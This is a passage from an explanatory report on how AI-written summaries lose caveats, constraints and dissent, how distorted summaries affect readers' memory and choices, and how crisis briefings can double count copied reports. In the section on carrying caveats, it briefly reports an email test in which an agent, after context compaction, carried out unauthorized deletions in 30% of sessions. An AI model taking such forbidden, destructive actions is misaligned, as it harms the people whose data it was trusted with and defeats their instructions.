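| Model | No compression | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 95% | 80% | 45% | 15% | 5% |
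| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 10% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 5% |

The models read the full list almost perfectly, so the compression caused the loss. The exact percentages are unreliable, because each seems to come from only 20 questions and GPT-5.4 did better at 5 times than at 2 times.

The paper's main result, 40% recall after 36.7-fold compression, is harder to accept. The original facts averaged about 55 characters, so a 3,000-character summary could hold about 54 of the 2,000 verbatim, or under 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 0% at milder compression in the table.

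The test was deliberately extreme, since every fact mattered equally and none could be inferred from another. Ordinary reports contain more repetition and more details that readers can do without. Still, a model can't fit 2,000 measurements into half a page, even when told to be careful. In the headline test, the model did report that it lacked the missing facts, but only when asked.

### Are task constraints like caveats?

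Much of this evidence concerns instructions to an agent, whereas a briefing mostly needs caveats on claims. But an instruction such as "Don't touch the billing code" limits a task much as a caveat such as "only in the river district" limits a finding. Both are short and often appear only once, and the surrounding text makes sense without them. The specifications that survived compaction resemble a report's main findings.

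A hedge is usually in the same sentence as its claim, so a model that copies the sentence keeps both. A side constraint is an instruction that stands alone, so it should be lost more easily than a hedge. A limitation in a separate methods section is more like a side constraint, because a model can report the result without returning to that section. Caveats can also weaken gradually, as when "possible" becomes "likely", and a check for whether a constraint is present would miss that.

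The comparison is therefore good evidence that models lose conditions faster than main content, but it doesn't show what share of caveats survive. The handoff summaries that Du and colleagues tested had lost much of the original uncertainty after one pass. Nobody appears to have tracked caveats on claims through several rounds of real summarizing.

### Going back to the originals

The most direct remedy is to base each summary on the original text instead of an earlier summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested this with a series of agents that left each other 300-character notes. A new agent that received the complete record did about as well as one that had done the earlier work itself.

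The researchers compared notes based on the full record with notes based on the previous note and the agent's own experience. In the ten test settings where each model lost the most, repeated rewriting accounted for 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. The share was 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, because that model also lost a lot in a single compression.

For collections too large to reread in full, bringing back source passages at each merge also helps. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, this beat plain merging on legal and narrative texts with Llama 3.1 models. Methods that used the passages to correct partial summaries tended to work best with passages extracted word for word.

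If the last layer checks each claim against its source, it can restore a caveat that an earlier summary dropped, but it probably can't restore a finding that was left out entirely. Just making the originals available may not help. Salle and colleagues saved the full record to a file and told the agent where it was, but task scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one test fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't measure whether the agents used the file to recover lost rules. An office should require the check against sources.

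Adding a layer of summaries can sometimes preserve more. If a model keeps about 90% of constraints from 10,000 tokens but 36% from 100,000, splitting a 100,000-token record into ten pieces and merging the ten short summaries could keep about 81% (0.9 × 0.9). That estimate assumes the merge works as well as the first pass, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. Using a cheap model for the lower layers is risky. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on replicating research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, though Claude Opus 4.6's hardly changed.

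### Carrying caveats in separate fields

Another remedy is to store qualifiers in text that models don't rewrite. *ConCise* adds a short conclusion after each round of research and never compresses the earlier ones, although the notes grow with every round. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any lasting constraint to a separate list, which the system then attached to every summary.

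The list kept 90% to 95% of the constraints in all three settings. On the chat records, changing the ordinary summary prompt to include an instruction to preserve constraints raised retention only from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another. The list probably did better because the model read one message at a time, whereas with a constraints heading it still had to find every constraint in one long pass.

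For a briefing, the first layer could create a record for each finding:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | 12 wells may be unsafe |
| Hedge, quoted | "may be" |
| Sample | 40 wells in the river district |
| Source | Provincial health office |
| Method | Laboratory test |
| Location in the original | Report 10, page 4 |

A program would copy these records unchanged from layer to layer, and a model would only write the prose around them. The records resemble the forms that Cunningham and colleagues used for speeches and the "Knowledge Objects" of Zahn and Chana, which store each fact under a fixed key. Zahn and Chana's store returned every fact correctly in the compression tests, which is nearly guaranteed when the questions match the keys. Accuracy fell to 80% when they phrased the questions awkwardly.

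Documents are also harder to handle than conversations. The constraint extractor read only what users wrote, but a report can qualify a finding anywhere, including in a footnote or an appendix. A detail that fits none of the fields is lost, just as it would be in an ordinary summary, so each record needs a field for anything unusual and a link to the original passage.

Even when a caveat survives to the last layer, the final text may not reflect it. In the email test, restating the instruction right after compaction reduced the share of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30% to 13%. Someone still has to compare the finished briefing with the records, especially after the last cut for length.

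## What readers believe after a distorted summary

An error in a summary does little harm if readers notice and discount it. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether they do, using a scene that people had watched. The study first counted the errors in model-written summaries of short videos, then measured how one wrong detail affected people's memory.

### Twenty summaries of a car crash

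The team made two 25-second clips with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up. One clip has a stop sign at the corner and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT and Gemini each summarized each clip five times. According to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, the team prompted them for a neutral account of everything relevant, in at least 300 words.

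TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* reports that all 20 summaries contained errors, between 7 and 21 each. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the 19 details the researchers had listed as central. Nineteen of the 20 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. ChatGPT and Gemini omitted about the same share, but ChatGPT more often invented things, such as other vehicles. Gemini got something important wrong in all ten of its summaries, often the direction of the turn or the order of events, while ChatGPT did so in three of ten.

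The models probably failed to recognize the crash in the video. They didn't omit it to save space, because they had about 300 words to describe 25 seconds. A model summarizing a written report doesn't have to recognize events in video, so the 51.6% figure is a poor estimate of how much a summary of documents leaves out.

### Misremembering a road sign

In the second part, people recruited online watched a clip and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a 21-sentence summary by ChatGPT, one sentence at a time. Half read a version with the correct sign, and the rest read one in which the researchers had changed the stop sign to a yield sign, or the reverse. The researchers then asked participants which sign had been in the video and told them to answer from their memory of the video.

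The analysis covered 328 people. After the accurate summary, 83.6% identified the right sign, compared with 44.8% after the misleading one, a difference of about 39 points. Not all of the 55.2% who got the sign wrong after the misleading summary necessarily acquired a false memory from it, because 16.4% of the people with the accurate summary also got the sign wrong. The accurate summary may also account for some of the difference, by reminding its readers of the right sign.

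Among participants who read the wrong sign, 46.3% of those who had learned that an AI wrote the summary still answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those who believed a professional transcriber wrote it. The difference could be due to chance. Trust in AI and experience with chatbots made no difference either.

The result fits a long line of research on the misinformation effect, in which information that people receive after an event changes what they report about it. Readers end up with a false belief about the sign, but the experiment doesn't show whether the summary replaced a correct memory or supplied a detail they had never noticed. Someone who missed the sign has good reason to accept the version in the text.

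### From a road sign to a report

The memory test used a planted error, the swapped sign, but the most striking fault in the models' own summaries was omission. The test therefore can't show how leaving a crash out of a summary affects someone's memory of it. A road sign is also easy to overlook, and people would probably remember more reliably that a car hit someone.

A reader can reopen a report, while the participants had to answer from memory about the clip. Most people who read a briefing have also never seen its sources, so they have no memory for the summary to distort. The experiment therefore applies most directly to people who already know the original, such as an official who attended the meeting or an analyst who read the reports last week. Other readers may well accept a summary's errors at least as readily, but this experiment didn't test that. According to Techno-Science's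 *ChatGPT can alter your memories*, the team plans to study real police videos, which would allow tests with longer documents.

In another experiment, described in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, participants either read an AI summary of an article or discussed the article with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and some of the chatbots introduced false points. Participants then answered 15 questions about the article's content, five of them about the false points. The MIT Media Lab, which ran the study, found that misleading conversations produced more false recollections than misleading summaries did. A leader who questions a chatbot about a flawed summary may therefore end up more misled than one who only reads it.

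### How certainty affects belief

Models often turn "may be" into "is", which matters only if readers respond to the difference. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a review of controlled experiments, concludes that expressions of uncertainty can change how much people rely on a language model. To isolate the effect, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on it. Readers who have seen only the summary are in a similar position, because its wording is their main clue to how strong the evidence is.

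In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the advice was correct made less difference (about 5.8 against 5.7). Explaining the system's uncertainty didn't change participants' confidence.

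The comparison suggests that people respond more to a system's confidence than to its accuracy. But the shift was small, at a quarter of a point, and taking advice on a decision isn't the same as reading a summary. In the study by Peters and colleagues, changing the tense of a conclusion also had only a modest effect on readers.

### Trust in summaries of research

Readers who could recognize text written by a model might protect themselves by being more careful with it. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 69 people with a background in statistics or computing, most of whom held or were working towards a doctorate. Each participant judged abstracts for three machine-learning papers. Each abstract was either the original, the original edited by the small open model Llama 3.1 (8B), or a new version that the model wrote from the full paper. The researchers told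 about half the participants which type they were reading.

The others had to guess, and they were right in 35 of 98 cases, about what they would get by chance with three options. Of the 33 abstracts the model had written alone, they recognized three and mistook 20 for human work. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Abstract | Authorship hidden | Authorship stated |
|---|---|---|
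| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |

Readers trusted human-written text more when told who wrote it, but being told hardly changed their trust in the model's abstracts. Akpinar and colleagues cite other research in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust, so the effect of a label seems to depend on the setting. With so few readers, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

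These ratings measure how much readers trusted the abstracts, not whether the abstracts deserved that trust. Even specialists can't tell from style which summaries need checking. A label can show them which ones do, but in the road-sign experiment it didn't stop people from absorbing the error.

### Reframed summaries and choices

A summary can also change the tone of its source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews, and a fifth model classified every text as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's tone differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases. GPT-3.5 and small open models wrote the summaries, so the rate may be lower today.

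The team also asked people whether they would buy the products. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people said yes 83.7% of the time after reading positive AI summaries and 52.3% after reading the original reviews. This gap probably overstates the effect of a typical summary, because when models changed the tone of a review, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which should make people less keen to buy.

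In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a tighter test with 278 people and preregistered hypotheses. They took Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, and reversed the tone of some while keeping the sentence structure, for instance by changing "fast" autofocus to "slow". Participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They rated it after reading its description, again after reading either the AI summary or a set of customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other.

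Participants' opinions and stated intentions moved toward the summary, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. When the summary conflicted with the customer reviews, people sided more with the reviews, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Order mattered most, because participants anchored on whichever source they read first. Reviews could shift an anchor set by the summary, but a summary couldn't shift one set by the reviews. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more.

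Both studies measured what people said they would do. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this field, notes that observed choices are stronger evidence than stated intentions. Buying garbage bags is also a very different decision from ordering an evacuation. The finding on order is the most likely to apply to both, because it concerns how people combine two accounts of the same thing.

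Wang, Goyal and colleagues cite a study by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries led readers to see polarized online discussions as balanced. Adding the percentage of commenters who agreed made readers conform more to the majority. Stating how many people hold each view is a sensible remedy for false consensus, but it can also push readers toward the majority view.

Summaries may also leave readers less able to notice errors later. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People who used chatbot digests learned about a topic faster than those who used ordinary web search, but their knowledge was shallower and they could offer fewer concrete facts. By contrast, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, found that people recalled more facts after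 reading AI-written summaries of historical events than after reading human-written ones. These results are compatible because the first compares summaries with sources and the second compares two kinds of summary. If readers remember model-written text more easily, they may also remember its errors more easily.

### Errors that readers can and can't see

Readers can spot some errors without checking the source. TecnoAndroid describes an AI-written police report that said an officer had turned into a frog. The software had picked up audio from the cartoon *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. A careful reader can also notice a total that doesn't match its parts, or two sentences that contradict each other.

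A plausible error in a summary is hard to spot without checking the source. In December 2024, Apple's notification software sent an alert saying the BBC had reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had killed himself. He was alive, as Clubic's *L'IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n'ont jamais existé* recounts. Nothing in the notification revealed the mistake, but readers could have found it by opening the BBC's report.

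When a summary omits a fact, it contains no sentence about that fact for readers to check. If a summary of a car accident leaves out the collision, it reads like a complete account of a car turning at a junction.

| Distortion | Visible in the summary alone? | Found by checking each sentence against its source? |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd or contradictory statement | Yes | Yes |
| Plausible wrong number, name or date | No | Yes |
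| Lost hedge or widened scope | No | Yes, if the checker compares the wording as well as the facts |
| False link between true events | Rarely | Only if the checker looks for the link itself |
| Disagreement presented as agreement | No | Often not, since one source may support the sentence |
| Missing finding | Only where readers expect one | No |

The last row has an exception for kinds of text that readers expect to contain certain information. In the study of research abstracts, one reader complained that an abstract contained no results and no numbers. Similarly, if a briefing template has a line for the sample tested and another for who disagrees, an empty line is easy to see. A finding that fits none of the lines can still be left out without readers noticing.

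### What human review can repair

Human review works best on claims that a person can look up. In an experiment reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people who used an AI search tool to compare products relied too much on its wrong answers. Highlighting doubtful passages in colour substantially increased how often they spotted errors and made their decisions more accurate. However, highlighting depends on the system's own confidence and cannot flag information that the system left out.

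Source links also have mixed effects. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that access to sources helps people identify wrong answers, but also that citations can raise trust even when the sources barely support the claim. A reviewer who sees a link but doesn't open it may therefore be worse off than one who sees no links.

The road-sign experiment suggests that reading a summary can change a person's memory of the original. Memory is therefore a poor substitute for the source when checking one, but offices often ask someone who attended the meeting or read the file to approve the summary, assuming they would notice a mistake.

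This complicates rules that rely on human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override an output and be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Clubic argues that the participants were misled even though they knew the text came from an AI. That goes slightly too far, because knowing that an AI wrote a text is different from being trained to distrust it, and the participants couldn't replay the video. The result is a good reason to require reviewers to have the source open, but weaker evidence that training is useless.

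Whether a reviewer reads the source or the summary first may matter as much as the warning. A reviewer could read the source first, write down its main findings and limits, and then compare these notes with the summary. The notes would record what the reviewer thought before the summary could influence it, and the comparison would show which findings the summary left out. Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on model-written summaries. If the reviewer has already read the summary, the Amazon experiment suggests that reading the originals straight afterwards can still shift the first impression. A second reviewer adds little if both started from the same summary.

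Reading every source in full would defeat the purpose of a summary, so an office may have a reviewer read a random sample. This gives a fair estimate of how often the model omits something important, but it rarely catches an omission in a particular briefing. If only one of 20 reports mentions a cracked dam and the reviewer reads three, the chance of reading that one is 15%. Citations offer a better way to choose which reports to read. When every sentence in the summary names the report it came from, the office can list the reports that contributed little or nothing and have the reviewer start with those.

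## Which distortions would most bias a crisis briefing

In the first hours of a crisis, only a few people have seen what happened, and most reports repeat what those few said. Officials hedge because they don't know yet, and agencies contradict each other because they looked at different places or times. Any of the distortions described so far can affect a summary of such reports, but some do far more harm than others when leaders must act on it the same day.

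### What crisis reports are like

Professional situation reports often state when their information was current and where it came from. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, searched 56 reports on Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, and found 395 phrases giving such dates and 413 naming sources, or about seven of each per report. Without them, a reader can't tell which of two death tolls is newer or better sourced.

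Copying is common even in ordinary news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), a program matched 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 with a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is higher, because many of the articles' copies weren't in the sample. The researchers labelled 150 of the matched pairs and found that 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, and 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate. Most of the rest were syndicated articles or press releases. Copying is probably more common in a crisis, when few reporters can reach the scene, but the study didn't measure that.

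The researchers also tested whether models treat copies of a report as independent confirmation. They made up claims about invented people, showed four models either one report of each claim or several identical reports from different outlets, and asked whether the claim was true. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three copies. For phi4, another open model, the share rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after a single report.

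Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder to mislead. It accepted 64% of false claims after one report and 76% after three copies, a difference that could be due to chance. But it accepted every false claim when the three reports had different wording, as happens when several newsrooms rewrite one agency story. None of these models is current, and they judged single claims instead of writing summaries. The experiment shows how copies could mislead a model, but it doesn't measure how often they distort a briefing.

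### Tests and current use

No published test appears to measure how distortions in a model-written briefing affect a leader's decision in a crisis. *SmartBook* drafted situation reports for intelligence analysts as early as 2023. But *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, found no paper that evaluated whether AI support made decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated.

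The closest test is Kumar's comparison of 261 model-written reports with 121 professional ones on five disasters. Two DeepSeek models wrote their reports from up to 400 English-language tweets per day. An LLM judge checked how many of 15 standard topics, such as casualties and shelter, each report covered. On Cyclone Idai, this judge gave the best set of model reports 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference well within chance. The other three judges scored the professional reports higher.

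The model reports looked complete, but on the three main disasters they reproduced only 5% to 11% of the figures that agencies published the same day. Most of those figures had never appeared in the tweets, so a better model could not have found them either. The models also stated the date, issuing organization and authority of their reports less often than professionals did. Kumar's list of topics did not include hedges, so the test did not measure whether the models preserved them.

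*A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) was more favourable. Its system worked from humanitarian documents, and after five experienced practitioners assessed the output, the paper concluded that models can write accurate and verifiable situation reports. It also warned that gaps and inconsistencies in the documents carry over into the reports.

Governments are adopting AI for intelligence work before better tests exist. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced the agency's first intelligence report written without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expects AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analysis platforms within two years. They would help analysts draft assessments and verify findings, but people would still make the important decisions,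 according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, reports the director's view that the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* says some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, but the passage is about satellite and drone imagery and may not refer to written briefings. The article also lists how much confidence to place in machine-generated insights as an open question.

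### An invented attack

A small calculation shows how much each distortion can matter. Suppose a government loses contact with a border post overnight. Based on earlier losses of contact, officials estimate a 20% chance that someone attacked it. Three reports then describe an attack, but all three come from one witness, whose account is three times as likely if there was an attack as if there wasn't. A patrol reports that the area is quiet, which is three times as likely if there was no attack.

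Bayes' rule combines these by multiplying odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each independent report

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The witness multiplies the odds by 3 and the patrol divides them by 3.

| How the briefing treats the reports | Odds | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the witness once and keeps the patrol's report | 0.25 × 3 ÷ 3 = 0.25 | 20% |
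| Drops the patrol's report | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 43% |
| Counts the witness three times and keeps the patrol's report | 0.25 × 27 ÷ 3 = 2.25 | 69% |
| Counts the witness three times and drops the patrol's report | 0.25 × 27 = 6.75 | 87% |

Suppose instead that the government has a single report, which says the post "may" have come under attack. A report this cautious might be only 1.5 times as likely if there was an attack as if there wasn't, which raises the chance of an attack from 20% to 27%. If the summary turns "may have" into "has", a reader might treat the report as 6 times as likely and put the chance at 60%.

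Whether these errors change the decision depends on how large a loss acting would bring. Suppose sending troops means a loss of 2 units, and an attack means a loss of 5, which sending troops would prevent entirely. Sending them makes sense when the chance of an attack is above 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The sound readings of 20% and 27% are below that threshold, while every distorted reading is above it.

The same errors can also cause false reassurance. If the three copied reports came from one official who denied an attack and the patrol had seen smoke, the sound estimate would still be 20%. Dropping the patrol's report would lower it to 8%, and also counting the official three times would lower it to under 1%. Counting copies as separate reports biases a briefing toward the most repeated account, whether alarming or calming.

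The ratios are invented, and officials in a real crisis would have to guess them. Treating the two extra copies as independent multiplies the odds by 9 here only because the witness is fairly credible. For a less credible witness, with a ratio of 1.5, it would multiply them by 2.25.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

People made similar errors before language models existed. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies gave their joint judgement on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in a classified National Intelligence Estimate. They also published a shorter public version as a white paper. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in a July 2004 report. The table shows the changes from that report that the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* describes.

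| Subject | Classified estimate | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that" Iraq has continued them | Iraq has continued them |
| Chemical stocks | "Although we have little specific information", probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred" tons, with no mention of the thin evidence |
| Chemical production | "We assess that" Iraq has resumed making mustard, sarin and two other agents | Iraq has resumed production, "probably including" these agents |
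| Drones | Probably intended to deliver biological agents, with a footnote in which Air Force intelligence disagreed | No footnote |
| Biological attack | Possible by bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, plus "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

These distortions removed an attribution to judgement, a caveat about the evidence and a dissent, and added a claim. The Air Force agency had primary responsibility for technical analysis of drones. The sentence about chemical production gained the word "probably", but it applies only to which agents Iraq was making, and the claim that Iraq was making any became a statement of fact.

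Intelligence officials told the committee that they had removed "we judge" and "we assess" for style, because the white paper would represent the whole government. Nobody could explain who had added the words about the homeland. The committee's vice-chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV, pointed out that every change made Iraq look more dangerous. Editors can evidently distort a document in one direction while believing that some of their changes are cosmetic.

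The comparison with language models has limits. The white paper began as a separate document in May 2002 and was later merged with declassified parts of the estimate, so it was only partly a summary. The committee also found that the estimate's conclusions overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it, as PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reported. Even a faithful summary would therefore have misled readers, though to a lesser degree.

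The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from a later presidential inquiry into the same failure, describes the same kind of double counting as in the invented attack. Almost all the intelligence about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission found that a stream of short daily articles to the president on one topic seemed to confirm a claim even when they all relied on the same source. Some articles attributed information to several sources without making clear that it rested mainly on one.

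Senior officials' follow-up questions made this worse, because the agencies often sent out the answers as new articles, and the growing number of articles could make the topic look more important to everyone else. The WMD Commission also criticized the phrase "most agencies believe", because it can hide the dissent of an agency that knows more than the majority. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that some later documents omitted a dissent by the State Department's intelligence bureau.

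### US standards for expressing uncertainty

In 2004, Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence products properly state their caveats and uncertainties. The 9/11 attacks and the Iraq estimate were the reasons, according to NIU, the US National Intelligence University. Intelligence Community Directive 203 put that requirement into practice in 2007. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and has had small amendments since. It requires analysts to express likelihood with one of these sets of terms:

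| Either term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

These terms limit some distortions better than others. In the invented attack, counting the witness three times and dropping the patrol's report turns "unlikely" into "very likely". A reader would notice that change if an earlier edition had used the right word. But dropping only the patrol's report raises the chance from 20% to 43%, and "unlikely" covers both. A briefing should therefore give the number along with the word.

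The directive separates likelihood, which describes the event, from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. Analysts must not put a likelihood term and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. For the border post, a briefing might state in one sentence that an attack is unlikely, and in the next that confidence is low because the evidence consists of one witness and one patrol. A model shortening this could cut the second sentence and keep the first. Nobody appears to have tested how often that happens, but earlier tests found that models often drop conditions stated separately from the main content.

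Other rules in the directive closely match the distortions in this reference. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate information from judgement, acknowledge significant contrary evidence and tell readers about significant differences between agencies. Recurrent products such as daily crisis reports must note any change in judgement. But the original directive didn't define confidence levels, and NIU found that analysts and agencies used them inconsistently. The directive still sets no percentages for them, so a model can't convert "moderate confidence" into an exact figure.

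### The distortions on five questions

The table compares the distortions by how often current models introduce them, whether their errors tend to go in the same direction, whether a reader can see them, whether desks that use the same model share them, and how they could affect a decision. The judgements are based on evidence from earlier sections and the worked case, and several are uncertain.

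| Distortion | How often | Lean | Visible to the reader? | Shared between desks? | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False consensus | Probably often, but few recent measurements | Toward the most repeated account | No | Very likely | Can reverse it |
| Certainty distortion | Small shifts very often, clear ones less so | Usually toward certainty | No | Likely | Can reverse it when few reports matter |
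| Neglect because of position | Small gaps in question tests, unclear for summaries | Against whichever report is badly placed | No | Likely if desks use the same order | Severe if the neglected report is the warning |
| Overgeneralization | Often in 2025, unclear now | Toward broader claims | No | Likely | Mostly changes where and how widely to act |
| Unsupported claims | Regularly | No clear lean | Only if absurd | Partly | Severe if the claim is central |

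Repeated summarizing isn't in the table because it mostly increases the other distortions.

Most governments compare several briefings before acting, so an error does more harm when the briefings share it. Suppose each of three ministries has a 30% chance of omitting the patrol's report. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three omit it is only 2.7%. If they use the same model, prompt and reports, that chance could approach 30%. The leader would then see three matching briefings and be more confident in an incomplete account.

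*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that AI agents sharing a model family or source material may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. No study appears to have measured how often several desks omit the same report. Errors that lean in the same direction should be the most likely to repeat across desks.

### A ranking, and the case against it

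False consensus should rank first, whether the model creates it by dropping a dissenting report or by counting copies of a report as separate evidence. Crisis reports often conflict or copy one another, so the model has many chances to make this error. It can shift the estimate more than a single lost hedge. Checking each sentence against its source can miss the error entirely, because every sentence could be accurate, as in the 87% briefing on the invented attack.

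Certainty distortion comes second. It affects the wording of almost any report, but a leader can still ask how anyone knows a claim that appears in the briefing, which they can't do for a patrol it leaves out.

Neglect of information because of its position in the source ranks third. Missing the only report of a cracked dam could lead to more deaths than any other error here, but when large current models answer questions, their accuracy varies only slightly with where the relevant information appears, and the evidence on summaries is mixed. Overgeneralization ranks fourth. Describing one attack as "attacks along the border" could send troops to the wrong places, though a map or a list of confirmed locations would reveal most such errors.

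Unsupported claims rank last, though they are the best-known fault. They don't consistently bias a briefing in one direction, a second run of the model or another desk may contradict them, and a reader who checks the source can usually find them. They still matter greatly when they concern a central fact, and an office that doesn't check sources should rank them much higher.

The best argument for a different order would put certainty distortion first. Researchers have measured it and its direction in models from 2026, whereas the clearest figures on omitted disagreement come from 2023. The effect of lost hedges also compounds across reports. Suppose three separate witnesses each report that the post "may" have come under attack, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A reader should then put the probability of an attack at 46%. If the summary makes all three reports definite, with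 a ratio of 6 each, the reader's estimate rises to 98%, which is higher than any figure in the table of copied reports. The Iraq white paper also removed hedges more often than dissents.

This argument is strong for crises in which several independent sources agree but none is sure. It is weaker when one account dominates the news, which is more typical of the first hours. Hedges are also easier to protect, since instructing a model to preserve certainty levels already reduces the lean toward overconfidence, and some recent GPT models err toward doubt instead. But instructions can't help a model identify which reports share an origin if that information isn't in the text. The two distortions rank close together, and a test of current models on conflicting crisis reports could reverse their order.

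### Safeguards for a deadline of hours

The first safeguard is to list the sources before summarizing. For each report, a person or a model fills in a record like the earlier one for the wells, adding who originally observed the event and when. At one minute per report, four people can finish 40 reports in 10 minutes. The summarizing model then receives one report from each origin, and the briefing gives the number of reports and the number of origins, for example "three reports, one witness".

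Removing duplicate reports works better than warning the model about them. Metales and colleagues inserted invented claims into 15,084 real news articles and showed the judging model only one report from each group of copies. Phi4 then accepted 9% of false claims, down from between 57% and 67%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. When the team left the copies in and added a note that all the reports came from one source, phi4 and Llama 3.2 hardly reacted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones.

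Software can find only some copies. A program that compared wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that three models had rewritten. A program that compared names, dates and numbers caught 91% of phi4's rewrites but only 17% of articles that journalists had reworked from a shared source. It can also treat a contradiction as a copy, because "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" name the same person. A person should check every report the software marks for removal. Otherwise, the step meant to prevent double counting may delete reports that disagree.

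Telling the model to count each source once is also risky. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models a yes-or-no question with two sources, each with three reports. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt disclosed how closely the reports from one source depended on each other. When a source's three reports agree, they are worth one independent report if they are pure copies and three if their errors are independent. In two intermediate cases, they were worth about 1.3 and 1.7.

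When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044, a typical miss of about 21 percentage points. Without the instruction, both had been almost exactly right. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate with independent errors, but more accurate with pure copies. Opus and Sol come from rival companies but made nearly the same mistake, so switching suppliers won't always make desks independent. Someone has to decide whether three reports repeat one observation or contain three, which an instruction alone can't determine.

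Evidence can also be combined outside the model. In *Split the Labor* (2026), a model interprets each piece of evidence and a formula combines the results, giving less weight to sources that depend on each other. *LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method, groups evidence with a common source before applying Bayes' rule. Under a deadline, a spreadsheet is enough if it has a starting probability and a rough likelihood ratio for each original source. It is mainly useful for showing whether the decision depends on one report. If it does, someone should read that report in full.

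A template should reserve lines for the information that models tend to lose:

- what each agency concludes, and which of them disagree
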